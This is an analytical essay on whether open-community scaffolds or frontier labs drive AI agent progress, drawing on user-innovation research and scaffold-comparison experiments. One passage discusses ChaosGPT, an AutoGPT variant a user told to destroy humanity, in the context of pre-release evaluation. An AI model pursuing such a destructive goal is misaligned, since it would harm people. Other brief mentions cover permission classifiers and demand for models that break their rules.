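# Whether open community scaffolding or frontier labs set the pace of AI agent capabilities

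## What scaffolding is and what it would mean to set the pace

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets the model act. On its own, the model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it retains nothing from one request to the next unless that information is sent again. The software that makes up for these limits is called a scaffold or, increasingly, a harness, a near-synonym. Anthropic makes the distinction between model and harness in the glossary for its coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

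Training a leading model takes so much money and so many chips that only a few companies do it. These frontier labs include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A programmer needs only an account with one of them to write a scaffold, which has led to the idea that people working in the open, rather than the labs, set the pace at which agents improve. Whether this is true depends partly on what a scaffold adds to a model and partly on what "pace" means.

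### A model in a loop

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of available commands. The model requests a test run, and the scaffold runs the tests and sends back the result, three failures. The model then requests the faulty code and its tests, and the scaffold returns the contents of both files. The model's next output contains an edit to the code and a request to run the tests again, and this time all three pass. Finally, the model produces a sentence of plain text with no command in it, and the absence of a command ends the loop.

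A programmer can also stop the loop from outside, with a cap on spending or on the number of rounds. A cap of two rounds would have ended this job just before the edit.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what the software and the model exchange on each round. The scaffold appends the latest result to everything that came before and sends the whole text again. If the opening text is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and each round adds 2,000, the fiftieth request is 108,000 tokens long and all fifty total 2.95 million. In general, *n* rounds with an opening of *p* tokens and an increment of *k* total *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of *n*. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation. When a new request begins with an exact copy of the old one, the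 server reuses its earlier work, and the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in line with the length of the job. The Codex team once lost part of that saving, without any change to the model, because its scaffold listed some tools in an inconsistent order.

### What a full scaffold adds

The loop itself needs very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, the smallest of which has roughly 100 lines and a single tool, a command line. Commercial products give the model separate tools for reading and editing files, searching, and fetching web pages, and they add much else around the loop.

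Much of that extra code manages the text that accumulates during a job. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once, and a long job will exceed it. *Agents' Last Exam (2026)* describes a control cycle common to Claude Code, Codex and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. After each tool result, the software checks the length of the accumulated text and, if it exceeds a threshold, compresses the history before calling the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compression can lose instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that loads at the start of every session. That file is a simple form of memory. Claude Code also saves its own notes between sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first.

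Permissions determine which commands run immediately, which need a person's approval and which never run. When a user's settings block a command, the scaffold returns a rejection message instead of the result, and the model typically tries another approach. Some scaffolds can also start sub-agents, which are additional model runs with their own context windows. A sub-agent does part of the job and returns only a summary, which keeps its false starts out of the main conversation. *Beyond the Model* (2026) notes that using sub-agents requires extra coordination and communication. Plugins let third parties add tools, instructions or checks without rewriting the scaffold. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

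*Scaffolded LLMs* adopts a 2023 definition by Millidge, which requires only that a scaffold be a program that wraps a model and chains several calls to it. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it can change nothing outside its own text, and without controls, nobody can tell whether it did what its final message reports. The condition about context seems too strict because, read literally, it excludes the simplest agents, which work even though they let their history accumulate.

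According to Macedo, a scaffold requires no particular model and no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An outsider without access to those weights can therefore build every part described above.

### Who the builders are, and what "open" means

Hobbyists and volunteers build scaffolds for their own use or for fun, and give them away. OpenClaw, which users talk to through messaging apps, started this way; The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* calls it Steinberger's "original hobby project". Academics, such as the Princeton and Stanford researchers who built the 100-line agent, usually want to test an idea. Start-ups build scaffolds to sell, as Anysphere does with the coding tool Cursor, and answer to investors and paying customers. Frontier labs sell the scaffold and the model together.

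Lab employees who make tools for themselves are harder to classify. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, who then worked in an experimental division of Anthropic. Engineers across the company took it up so eagerly that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing them to. Claude Code is evidence of corporate leadership if Cherny counts as "the lab", but it resembles the hobbyists' projects if he counts as a user solving his own problem, although he had a salary and many colleagues to test it. Neither label is quite right, so such cases need a separate category.

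Builders also move between the community and the labs. In February 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. The sensible rule is to classify a feature by its builder's affiliation when it was first released. Under that rule, OpenClaw's early features remain hobbyist work even after Steinberger joins OpenAI.

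An open scaffold is one whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People can combine open or closed scaffolds with open or closed models. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subtasks and works through them, was open source but ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* OpenAI publishes the code of the command-line version of Codex, and Bolin notes that users can point it at any server with a compatible interface, including one that runs another developer's model. So an open scaffold can come from a lab. A hobbyist whose open scaffold calls a closed model still depends on that lab's prices, its terms of service and whatever it has trained the model to refuse. Using downloaded weights largely removes that dependence.

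### Three meanings of "pace"

Setting the pace might mean raising the ceiling, the hardest work that any agent can do at a given date. To find out who raises it, one would hold the model fixed and swap scaffolds, then hold the scaffold fixed and swap models. The case that the community sets the pace would be strong if its scaffolds beat a lab's own scaffold on that lab's own model by about as much as a new model usually adds. It would be weak if each new model in a bare loop overtook the old model in its best scaffold. Even then, community scaffolds would have made the higher level of capability available some months earlier. That could matter a good deal to anyone who had judged the old model safe to release based on a test with a plain scaffold.

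Priority, meaning who introduces a way of working first, looks easier to judge because it depends on dates. A way of working counts for the community if a public community version precedes the first lab version, and against it if the lab version came first. Public dates can mislead, though. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, by the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023), gives the example of chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Several outsiders discovered it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. People inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3, so only the public record would credit the outsiders.

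Dates alone also cannot show that anyone learned from anyone else. That requires evidence such as a copied file format, an acknowledgement, or a hire. When many people find the same thing within weeks, no single finder moved the date by much, although together they may have. Christiano thought AutoGPT and LangChain, a popular toolkit for chaining model calls, were examples of this, and that both caught on before they really worked.

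Setting the pace can also mean controlling adoption, that is, deciding when most people get a capability. The community would be setting the pace in this sense if large numbers of ordinary users ran agents through its software and labs hurried to follow. If use stays among enthusiasts until a lab ships a polished version, and then jumps, the lab decides. Steinberger's own account leans towards the lab. In the announcement quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that he next wanted to "build an agent that even my mum can use", and that this would take more thought about safety and access to the latest models and research. He already had a hugely popular open project and evidently did not think it was enough, though this is slightly weaker evidence because he was explaining a new job.

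Default settings have the same effect. Claude Code has a permission mode in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, instead of asking the user. Anthropic first made this the default only on certain subscription plans, then extended it in version 2.1.283 to all interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Programmers had long been able to let an agent run without asking if they looked for the setting, but this release changed what happens for those who never look.

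Evidence that a group set the pace in one of these senses does not show that it did so in the others. For example, a volunteer may publish a workflow a year before any lab does, yet most people may first encounter it in a lab's product, running on a model whose training accounts for most of the agent's capability.

### The argument of 2023

The strongest early statement of the claim that outsiders would lead appeared in the comments under Christiano's post of 31 July 2023, four months after AutoGPT. The post itself argued that publishing information on what agents can do makes the world safer. One of its supporting arguments was that if investors put billions into larger models and only millions into agents, cheap improvements to agents will go unused until a later surge of investment leads developers to adopt them all at once. Christiano called such a backlog an "overhang". He guessed that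 if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, progress would be slower by half a day later, and he was open to anything from zero to 0.9 days. On that estimate, slower progress later would offset part of any lead that outsiders gain in top agent capabilities.

A commenter known as habryka wrote that AutoGPT did not work. He had been looking for some time for a fair example of a task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a well-written prompt, and had found none. He expected that the fastest way to get capable agents was to train models end to end on complicated environments, so that the planning would happen inside the model instead of being written into the software.

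Another commenter replied by citing Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to control it. Voyager did much better than AutoGPT, and removing parts of its scaffold one at a time had shown that those parts mattered. The commenter predicted that for many tasks, "someone will hack together some scaffold monstrosity that does it passably well" before any lab has a trained model that does the task well. The commenter reasoned that training a model for a task is expensive, and the trainer pays before anything works. Running an existing model many times on the same task is cheap by comparison, so a tinkerer can spend generously on running it and approach what a better-trained model would do. The commenter expected the gap between the two methods to mostly close at some level of capability, but not soon.

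Habryka granted that Voyager was a good example but offered another explanation for it, which was that outsiders write scaffolds because they can't train the model. In his view, OpenAI would probably solve the same problem with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, and then add a thinner scaffold that contributed little.

The "monstrosity" argument is mainly that a passable agent for a given task will come from a scaffold first, though training may catch up. Habryka's argument is about how good an agent can get once a lab decides to focus on the task. Both can be true of the same task, in which case what matters is how long the lab takes to notice the task and train for it. Voyager showed that a scaffold's parts can matter in a game with a convenient text interface, but it can't settle that question because it included no comparison with a model trained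 for the job.

Christiano disagreed with habryka more directly. He expected the advantage of written-out reasoning, tool use and task-splitting over quick answers to keep growing, and thought end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He gave even odds that splitting tasks across separate contexts would bring a gain as large and obvious as chain of thought had. The outward form of current agents fits his picture fairly well. Claude Code and Codex still issue readable commands in an explicit loop, and Claude Code's sub-agents are exactly the separate-context arrangement he had in mind. But a lab can train a model to use such a loop, so we can't tell from the form how much of the ability comes from the software.

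Another commenter proposed asking of any agent what people would have tried anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that a user had told to destroy humanity. The commenter argued that somebody was going to build ChaosGPT whatever the labs did, so an evaluator who tried it first, in a controlled setting and before a model's release, would add little danger and might learn something. But building a better ChaosGPT than any user would have attempted was probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that this test is difficult to apply because nobody knows in advance what people will try.

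## What user-innovation theory predicts about agents

In 2023, Habryka and the commenters who disagreed with him were arguing about user innovation, though they didn't use the term. User innovation is what people build for their own use because nobody sells it. Scholars have studied it for fifty years, counting who built what in a range of industries and developing a theory of why. The theory's main texts are older than today's agents, so nobody shaped it to fit them, and researchers can test its predictions with dated records and experiments.

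### Who built the first versions

The research began with a 1976 study of 111 innovations in scientific instruments by Eric von Hippel, a professor at MIT's business school. He found that users had developed about 77% of them first. Later papers cite the study's figure as 80% or 82%.

*Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) defines a user as a person or firm that expects to benefit from using a product, and a manufacturer as one that expects to benefit from selling it. One company can be both. Boeing manufactures aircraft and uses metal-forming machines, so a better machine it builds for itself is a user innovation. The distinction also applies to single features. Householders use a light switch to turn on the light, but only electricians use its wiring, so an electrician who makes the switch easier to install is a user innovator. Applying the distinction to single features is useful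 for scaffolds, because their parts often come from different people.

Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, asked which users innovate. In 1985 they contacted about 178 people who worked with software for laying out printed circuit boards, and 136 answered. Of the responding firms, 23% had built their own system, and one had spent more than 25 person-years on it. Suppliers had told Urban and von Hippel that users would rarely build such software because it took too much money and expertise.

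They then looked for lead users, who have a need months or years before most of the market does and stand to gain a lot from a solution. The industry was moving towards packing components more densely. A statistical procedure for grouping similar respondents identified 38 who designed denser boards, had adopted the software earlier and were less satisfied with the products on sale. Of these, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the other 98. The contrast is less impressive than it looks because having built a system was one of the variables used to form the groups, and it separated them more sharply than any other.

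The rest of the study is better evidence. Engineers from five lead-user firms, including Bell Labs and Honeywell, specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of the firms already used. Urban and von Hippel then showed a wider sample of users one-page descriptions of this design and its rivals. Of these users, 78.6% chose the lead users' design first, and 4.9% chose the best commercial product. Only 6.5% chose a specialised system for curved boards, which the researchers had included to detect people who approve of anything new. But respondents judged a page of text rather than working software, and no group of ordinary users had produced a design for comparison.

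These users were also large companies with engineering departments, so the study is evidence that users innovate, and only weak evidence about hobbyists.

### Why users move first

Part of the reason is commercial caution. "Producers want to know that a lot of people will buy whatever it is," von Hippel said in a radio interview, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Customer-Inventor Revolution*. Users only need to want it themselves. The same logic applies to needs that a producer refuses to serve, such as those of people who want a model to break its rules.

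Users' needs also vary more than products do. Mass-market manufacturers make a few versions that suit most buyers fairly well, which leaves some buyers badly served. In a sample of people who used the security features of Apache, a free web server, 19% had modified the software to suit themselves, and they were more satisfied than those who had not.

Someone with an unusual need could hire a specialist, but their interests differ because the specialist wants to reuse parts and methods that will also suit other clients. The need is also hard to explain. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is hard to transfer from where it arose to where someone else can use it.

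In one of his examples, an outside group built a robot arm for a computer manufacturer that used a camera to place chips on circuit boards. The arm worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, because some boards were light yellow and the camera could not make out the metal pattern against them. The factory staff knew the boards varied in colour but had not mentioned it because they did not know it mattered, and the developers, whose samples were all green, had not thought to ask. Colour became relevant only when the developers decided to use a camera, so a longer list of requirements at the start would probably have missed it too.

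Agents often run into problems of this kind. A programmer may know that a project's tests fail unless a database is running, but realise that the agent doesn't know this only after watching it try to fix working code. The programmer can record the fact in Claude Code's file of standing rules, but someone must first notice that the agent needs it.

Users can experiment with little extra effort because they can do it during their normal activities. Von Hippel and two colleagues surveyed 291 mountain bikers in British Columbia and Washington State, and 19% had built new or modified equipment for their own use. One had noticed that the pedals spin when a rider takes both feet off them during a jump, which makes them hard to find again before landing. Only a rider who can already do the trick has this problem, and that rider can test a new pedal at every practice session. Most of the innovators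 used knowledge they already had, and only 16% strongly agreed that they had learned something new to build their idea.

Von Hippel calls this a low-cost innovation niche, and it is usually narrow. The same rider would have to take up another style of riding to innovate as well in it. Likewise, someone who runs a coding agent all day can test improvements to coding agents as part of that work, but has no comparable way to test improvements to agents that process insurance claims.

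All this explains why users build things, but other people benefit only if the builders share them, which they often do. Von Hippel defines free revealing as voluntarily giving up all intellectual property rights to an innovation and giving everyone equal access to the information. Between 1850 and 1875, even employees of rival English ironworks published their furnace improvements and the results. *Modeling a Paradigm Shift* (Baldwin and von Hippel, 2011) explains that some of the reasons for sharing are selfish, since other people may improve the design, the inventor gains a reputation, and secrecy costs money. The incentive weakens when competitors might benefit.

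Making something public is also much easier than getting people to use it. *User Innovation*, a review of the field by Franke and Lüthje (2020), points out that users gain little when strangers adopt their inventions, so they have little reason to promote them. Many useful inventions therefore spread less than they should.

### Design cost and communication cost

Baldwin and von Hippel also worked out when each kind of innovator will find a project worthwhile. An innovator goes ahead if the expected value *V* exceeds the sum of four costs:

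*V* > *d* + *c* + *u* + *t*

Here *d* is the cost of designing the thing and *c* the cost of communicating about it with other organisations or customers. Production costs *u*, and *t* covers transactions such as protecting the design, writing contracts and collecting payment. To isolate the first two costs, they subtract the others from the value and write *v* = *V* − *u* − *t*. The conditions then differ by type of innovator:

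- A single user goes ahead if *d* < *v*. Communication cost drops out, because the person who designs the thing is the person who needs it.
- A producer goes ahead if *d* + *c* is less than expected revenue, net of production and transaction costs.
- A user joins an open collaboration if the value of what others are likely to contribute exceeds the user's own communication cost. If *N* users take part and value their own portions at *v* on average, the total design cost can be anything up to *Nv*.

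A scaffold does well on all three, which I'll illustrate with invented figures. Suppose a programmer can write one in a weekend, with time worth $1,000, and expects it to save $3,000 worth of work. The programmer will build it even if nobody else hears of it. Suppose the programmer would also like extra features worth $2,000 but can't build them at a reasonable cost. Publishing the code takes an hour, worth $100. If 100 people see it, each has a 1% chance of contributing, and a typical contributor supplies a tenth of what is missing, the expected return is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $200, which is more than the cost of publishing. Sharing would stop being worthwhile if answering strangers' questions raised that cost to $400. With 100 contributors who each value their own part at $3,000, the project could take on up to $300,000 of design work, far more than any one of them would have paid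 for alone.

A start-up could also enter this market, but to attract the programmer it would have to charge less than the $1,000 it costs to build a scaffold, and it would compete with the free version.

Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion. No hobbyist could get that much use out of it. A producer with 10 million customers, each paying $200 a year more than it costs to serve them, would recover the money in six months. Open collaboration wouldn't work even if 100,000 people could contribute $10,000 each, because the formula counts only portions that are each worth more to their makers than they cost. A plugin that reads spreadsheets meets that condition because it is useful even if the rest of the project fails. A hundred-thousandth of a training run is useless alone, and a model's weights depend on one another too closely for volunteers to finish them separately. That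 leaves only producers, including companies that pay for the training and then publish the weights.

Baldwin and von Hippel expected mixtures, in which producers make the large, expensive components and users make many of the smaller ones. Intel designs processors, and companies, individuals and open projects write software for them. Game studios sell engines on which players build their own modifications. A frontier model running in scaffolds that other people built is a similar arrangement, so the analysis does not predict that the open community will displace the labs.

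Producing another copy of a scaffold is almost free, as with most software, but whoever runs it on a closed model pays for every call. The lab sets that price, so it partly determines which scaffolds are worth building.

Agents themselves are probably lowering design costs. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the month when programmers first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, compared with an average of 0.9 before. About two-thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded contributions that Claude had co-written. Some people may have installed Claude Code because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused the whole jump. If it caused much of it, one person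 can now build more scaffold features. Labs' costs fall too, but labs could always afford to write scaffolds, so the change probably matters more for outsiders.

### New functions and better performance

Users and manufacturers tend to invent different things. *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation* (Riggs and von Hippel, 1994) studied 64 innovations in two types of instrument used to analyse the surfaces of solid materials. Users tended to develop the innovations with high scientific importance, while manufacturers tended to develop those with high commercial importance.

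Von Hippel's book sorts the same innovations by what they improved. Users made 82% of the 17 that let an instrument do something new, such as producing images of magnetic regions too small for a microscope. They made 48% of the 23 that improved sensitivity, resolution or accuracy, but only 13% of the 24 that improved convenience or reliability. Manufacturers were the first to computerise the instruments' adjustments, for example. These percentages imply that users made about 28 of the 64 innovations, or 44%. That is far below the 77% in the 1976 study, so users' share depends a good deal on which improvements are counted.

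Sticky information would explain this pattern, since users know what they want to do and manufacturers know how to engineer a product. But manufacturers may instead have seen less profit in new functions, and von Hippel grants that the study did not control for this. He cites a later study, Ogawa (1998), that did control for expected profit. It examined 24 inventory-management innovations that the equipment maker NEC had developed jointly with the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven Japan. The retailer did more of the need-related design when knowledge of its needs was stickier, and less of the technical design when technical knowledge was stickier. This supports the sticky-information explanation, though the sample is small and comes from one pair of companies.

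### Doubts about the samples

Many of the highest percentages come from lists of successes. Researchers typically use trade publications and expert interviews to identify the most important innovations in a field, then look for whoever built the first working prototype. Such a list cannot show how common user innovation is. They also credit the prototype's builder with the innovation, even if a manufacturer spent years making the product dependable.

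According to Franke and Lüthje, national surveys in ten countries found that between 1.5% and 9.6% of people had developed or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years, which suggests that user innovation isn't rare. They answer the objection that most of these inventions are "small potatoes" by citing studies of 21 fields, from financial services to sports equipment, in which users originated up to 87% of the most important innovations.

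The answer is only partly convincing. "Up to 87%" gives only the highest result, so the figure in other fields could be much lower. The surveys cover ordinary people but show little about how important their innovations are, while the lists of important innovations include many made by firms and professionals. Neither shows what share of important innovations comes from hobbyists. Researchers may also have picked fields where they expected to find inventive users. The studies show that large contributions from users are normal in many fields, which is enough to take the idea seriously for agents but not to estimate a percentage.

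What counts as an innovation is also disputed. Older definitions required a product to reach the market, which would exclude Wikipedia because it is free. The *Oslo Manual*, an international guide to innovation statistics, dropped that requirement in 2018. Franke and Lüthje count any new, functional prototype that somebody uses.

The word "functional" is hard to apply to the early agents. Quispe and Xu describe AutoGPT and similar open projects of 2023 as "delegation mechanics without delegation capability". They had the loop and access to files, but the models were too weak. At the time, the best model could resolve only 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that uses real problem reports from software projects. By May 2025 the leading score on a human-checked version of the test was above 70%. A fair history therefore needs two dates for each feature, when it first appeared and when it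 began to work reliably. The community could easily have introduced a feature that became reliable only with a lab's new model.

### Predictions for agents

If agents follow the pattern of scientific instruments, the first public version of a new function should usually come from someone who wanted to use it. A new function might be a new kind of tool or a new way of dividing work among several model runs. Labs and start-ups should lead in ease of installation, speed, reliability and sensible default permissions. The prediction fails if dated records show that labs introduced most of the new functions, or that volunteers did most of the work on reliability.

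The theory predicts that most builders will be lead users, meaning people who already rely on agents as heavily as others will in a year or two, and that their inventions will reflect their own work. Von Hippel's analysis of whether users build or buy also implies that many will build nearly the same thing at about the same time. When several users share a need but are too few to attract a manufacturer, each may develop a solution separately. If many similar community tools appeared before any lab product, that would fit the theory well, and no single builder would have mattered much to the timing, as with chain of thought.

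The theory predicts that people who build scaffolds for their own use will publish them freely, while start-ups that compete on their scaffolds will publish less. Baldwin and von Hippel describe makers of embedded Linux software who shared some modules but not the ones they competed on. A lab that competes mainly on its models could likewise give its scaffold away, as OpenAI does with the command-line version of Codex.

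Baldwin and von Hippel also expect producers to watch lead users and adopt designs that have already worked in practice. For agents, this means labs should copy many community features after a lag, measured from the first community version to the first lab version. Once a good and cheap lab version exists, people who find building difficult should switch to it, while those who find it easy should start building for the next unmet need. Use of a feature should therefore jump when a lab ships it, especially since the original builders have little reason to promote their own versions.

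Joint design may be the labs' main protection. Baldwin and von Hippel expect producers to keep an advantage when a product and the system that produces it must be carefully designed together. The equivalent for agents is co-training, in which a lab trains a model inside the scaffold it will sell with the model. Experiments that swap scaffolds while holding the model fixed can test how much co-training matters. If it matters a great deal, outside scaffolds should do worse than the lab's own on that lab's model, but good ones should keep up if it matters little.

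The theory predicts much less about the upper limit of what agents can do. Most of these studies count innovations or rank their importance, and few measure how much each one improved the product, so users could invent 82% of the new functions in agents and still add less capability than one new model.

### Where the theory fits poorly

Scaffold builders depend on models they do not control. *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks* (von Hippel, 2002) sets out conditions under which networks of users can do without manufacturers entirely. Some users must have enough incentive to innovate, some must have an incentive to reveal what they make, and another condition concerns how innovations spread. Scaffold builders meet the first two. Their code also spreads easily, but code built on a closed model does nothing until somebody pays a lab to run the model.

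User innovators have depended on suppliers before. The first mountain bikers, for example, used drum brakes designed for motorcycles. But the brake maker could not alter the brakes after selling them, and it was not about to launch its own mountain bike. A lab can change or withdraw the model a scaffold uses, and it sells a competing scaffold. The theory should therefore fit builders who use open-weight models better than those who use closed ones.

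Start-ups are producers by definition, even when they publish their code. Baldwin and von Hippel restrict open collaboration to people who do not plan to sell the result, which excludes a company that gives away a scaffold in order to sell a hosted version. Many founders begin as users, though. In a study of rodeo kayaking, whose abstract appears in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, users innovate, form communities and then start small manufacturing businesses. Manufacturers with heavy capital investment enter later, as user innovation slows and the market settles. Mountain biking followed a similar path, with about half a dozen small assemblers in 1976 and the first mass-produced bike in 1982.

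Agents have not followed this sequence closely. The labs were involved from the start because they supplied the models. They began selling their own coding agents in 2025, while designs were still changing quickly, so outsiders may have had less time to develop their ideas than the kayakers did.

Lab engineers who build tools for their own work are the hardest case for using the theory to argue that outsiders lead. By von Hippel's definition they are users, just as Boeing is a user of machine tools, so Claude Code's early features may well count as user innovations. Users could then come first in agents even if the open community does not. The definition is broad, but it excludes what a firm develops to sell, and Riggs and von Hippel's data show that manufacturers can still be well ahead of users.

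Lab engineers also have the advantages that the theory usually attributes to outsiders. They write software themselves, so they know what programmers need, and they work alongside the people who understand the model, so little information has to be passed between organizations. A large lab can also justify projects that an individual cannot, because a small saving for each of its engineers adds up. The theory therefore predicts no clear lead for outsiders in coding agents.

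Outsiders' lead should be larger in work that few lab employees do. An accountant or a hospital pharmacist knows things about the job that a lab engineer would never think to ask about, and coding agents make it easier for such people to build a scaffold themselves. A record of who introduced which features should therefore separate coding from other work. If outsiders are no further ahead in accounting or pharmacy than in programming, their ideas probably don't come from sticky information.

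## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold contributes is to run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Published scores are weaker evidence because they come from separate teams with separate settings, and a team usually works harder on its own scaffold than on anyone else's. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists such scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench, ranging from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another.

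In 2026, several researchers compared scaffolds while holding the model and tasks fixed, and their results varied widely. The choice of scaffold made no detectable difference to the score in some tests, but changed it by 28 points in one. Estimates of the scaffold's effect on cost range from under 10% to a factor of 100.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

Ten points on an easy test may be worth less than two on a hard one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as the scaffold does. The calculation has four steps:

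1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the scaffold.
2. Measure the performance *q* of the same model with the scaffold.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *q* without the scaffold.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

In an invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of tasks on its own and 47% in a scaffold, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. Matching the scaffold's 7 points through training would take 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much compute, so the scaffold's gain is about 5. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the gain would be 10^1.4, or about 25. A high gain can therefore mean that the scaffold is good, or only that extra training does little for that task, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

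One of their real cases is LATS, a scaffold that has the model try several next steps, test them, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 10. But LATS samples five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each, so it can use up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the computation per problem. On a question-answering test, they estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS by drawing a line through two data points.

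These estimates are dated, since they describe the models of 2023, and Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers instead of running experiments. The estimates also often measure the gain over a model answering a plain prompt. Every coding agent on sale today has a loop and tools, so that gain is weak evidence of how much replacing one good scaffold with another would help. The unit also cannot be used where scaffolds arguably matter most. A bare model cannot play Minecraft at all, for example, so there is no sensible *p* to start from.

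### The largest gap

The widest accuracy gap among the controlled tests comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace put five models through three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- In planner-actor-rater, the same model writes a short plan, carries it out, then checks the answer and can send it back for more work.
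- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without any tools, and a fresh run carries it out.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each combination had three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. Starace registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data.

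On Level 2, Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% in ReAct and 83.7% in planner-actor-rater, a gap of 27.9 points. But the 83.7% excludes 43 of 258 runs that showed signs of a software fault. Anthropic's service had begun to return an error code that the standard programming library did not recognise. If those 43 runs count as wrong answers, the score falls to 69.8% and the gap to 14.0 points. Starace also calculated a gap of 13.7 points using only the questions that every combination had finished at least once, but this is not an independent check on the 14.0 because it still counts the failed runs as wrong.

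The true gap depends on how the 43 runs would have ended. It would have been 30.6 points if all of them had succeeded, and the lowest figure consistent with the data is 14. The fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long conversation, and long conversations are probably more common with hard questions, so 28 is likely somewhat too high.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It kept a full web browser where they had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Starace points out that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the structure of the loop with the choice of tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus 4.7's scores on them differed by only 1.3 points without the faulty runs, or 4.3 points with them. Either difference could be chance, so most of the headline gap for Opus could come from the tools.

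That is not true of every model. With all runs counted, Haiku 4.5 did 20.2 points better on Level 2 in planner-actor-rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini did 10.9 points better in planner-then-executor. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The structure of the loop can evidently matter a good deal, but which structure works better can depend on the model.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On Level 1, with the faulty runs left out, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points on Level 2, so the result may be specific to Anthropic's models or to the tools they had. To save money, Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off. That may overstate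 the benefit of scaffolds that make the model write a plan first, since a model with reasoning switched on would do some of that planning anyway.

The model still mattered more than the scaffold. With ReAct, Level 2 scores ranged from 31.4% for Haiku to 76.4% for GPT-5.5. Haiku is a small, cheap model, so that range partly reflects which models Starace chose.

### Similar scores and unequal bills in coding

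Tests on coding tasks mostly show smaller gaps. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds called Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. The 50 tasks came from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark and included repairing and building software through a command line. Qwen solved 48% of them in Goose and 50% in each of the other two scaffolds. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The largest gap, 8 points, amounts to four tasks, and two of the paper's tables differ by one or two solved tasks for four of the six model-scaffold combinations.

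Token use differed far more. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 41 times as many. With MiniMax, the ratio was 42.

Models give somewhat different output each time, so an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. The score gaps between scaffolds could therefore be no bigger than the differences between two runs of the same scaffold. To test this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line academic agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

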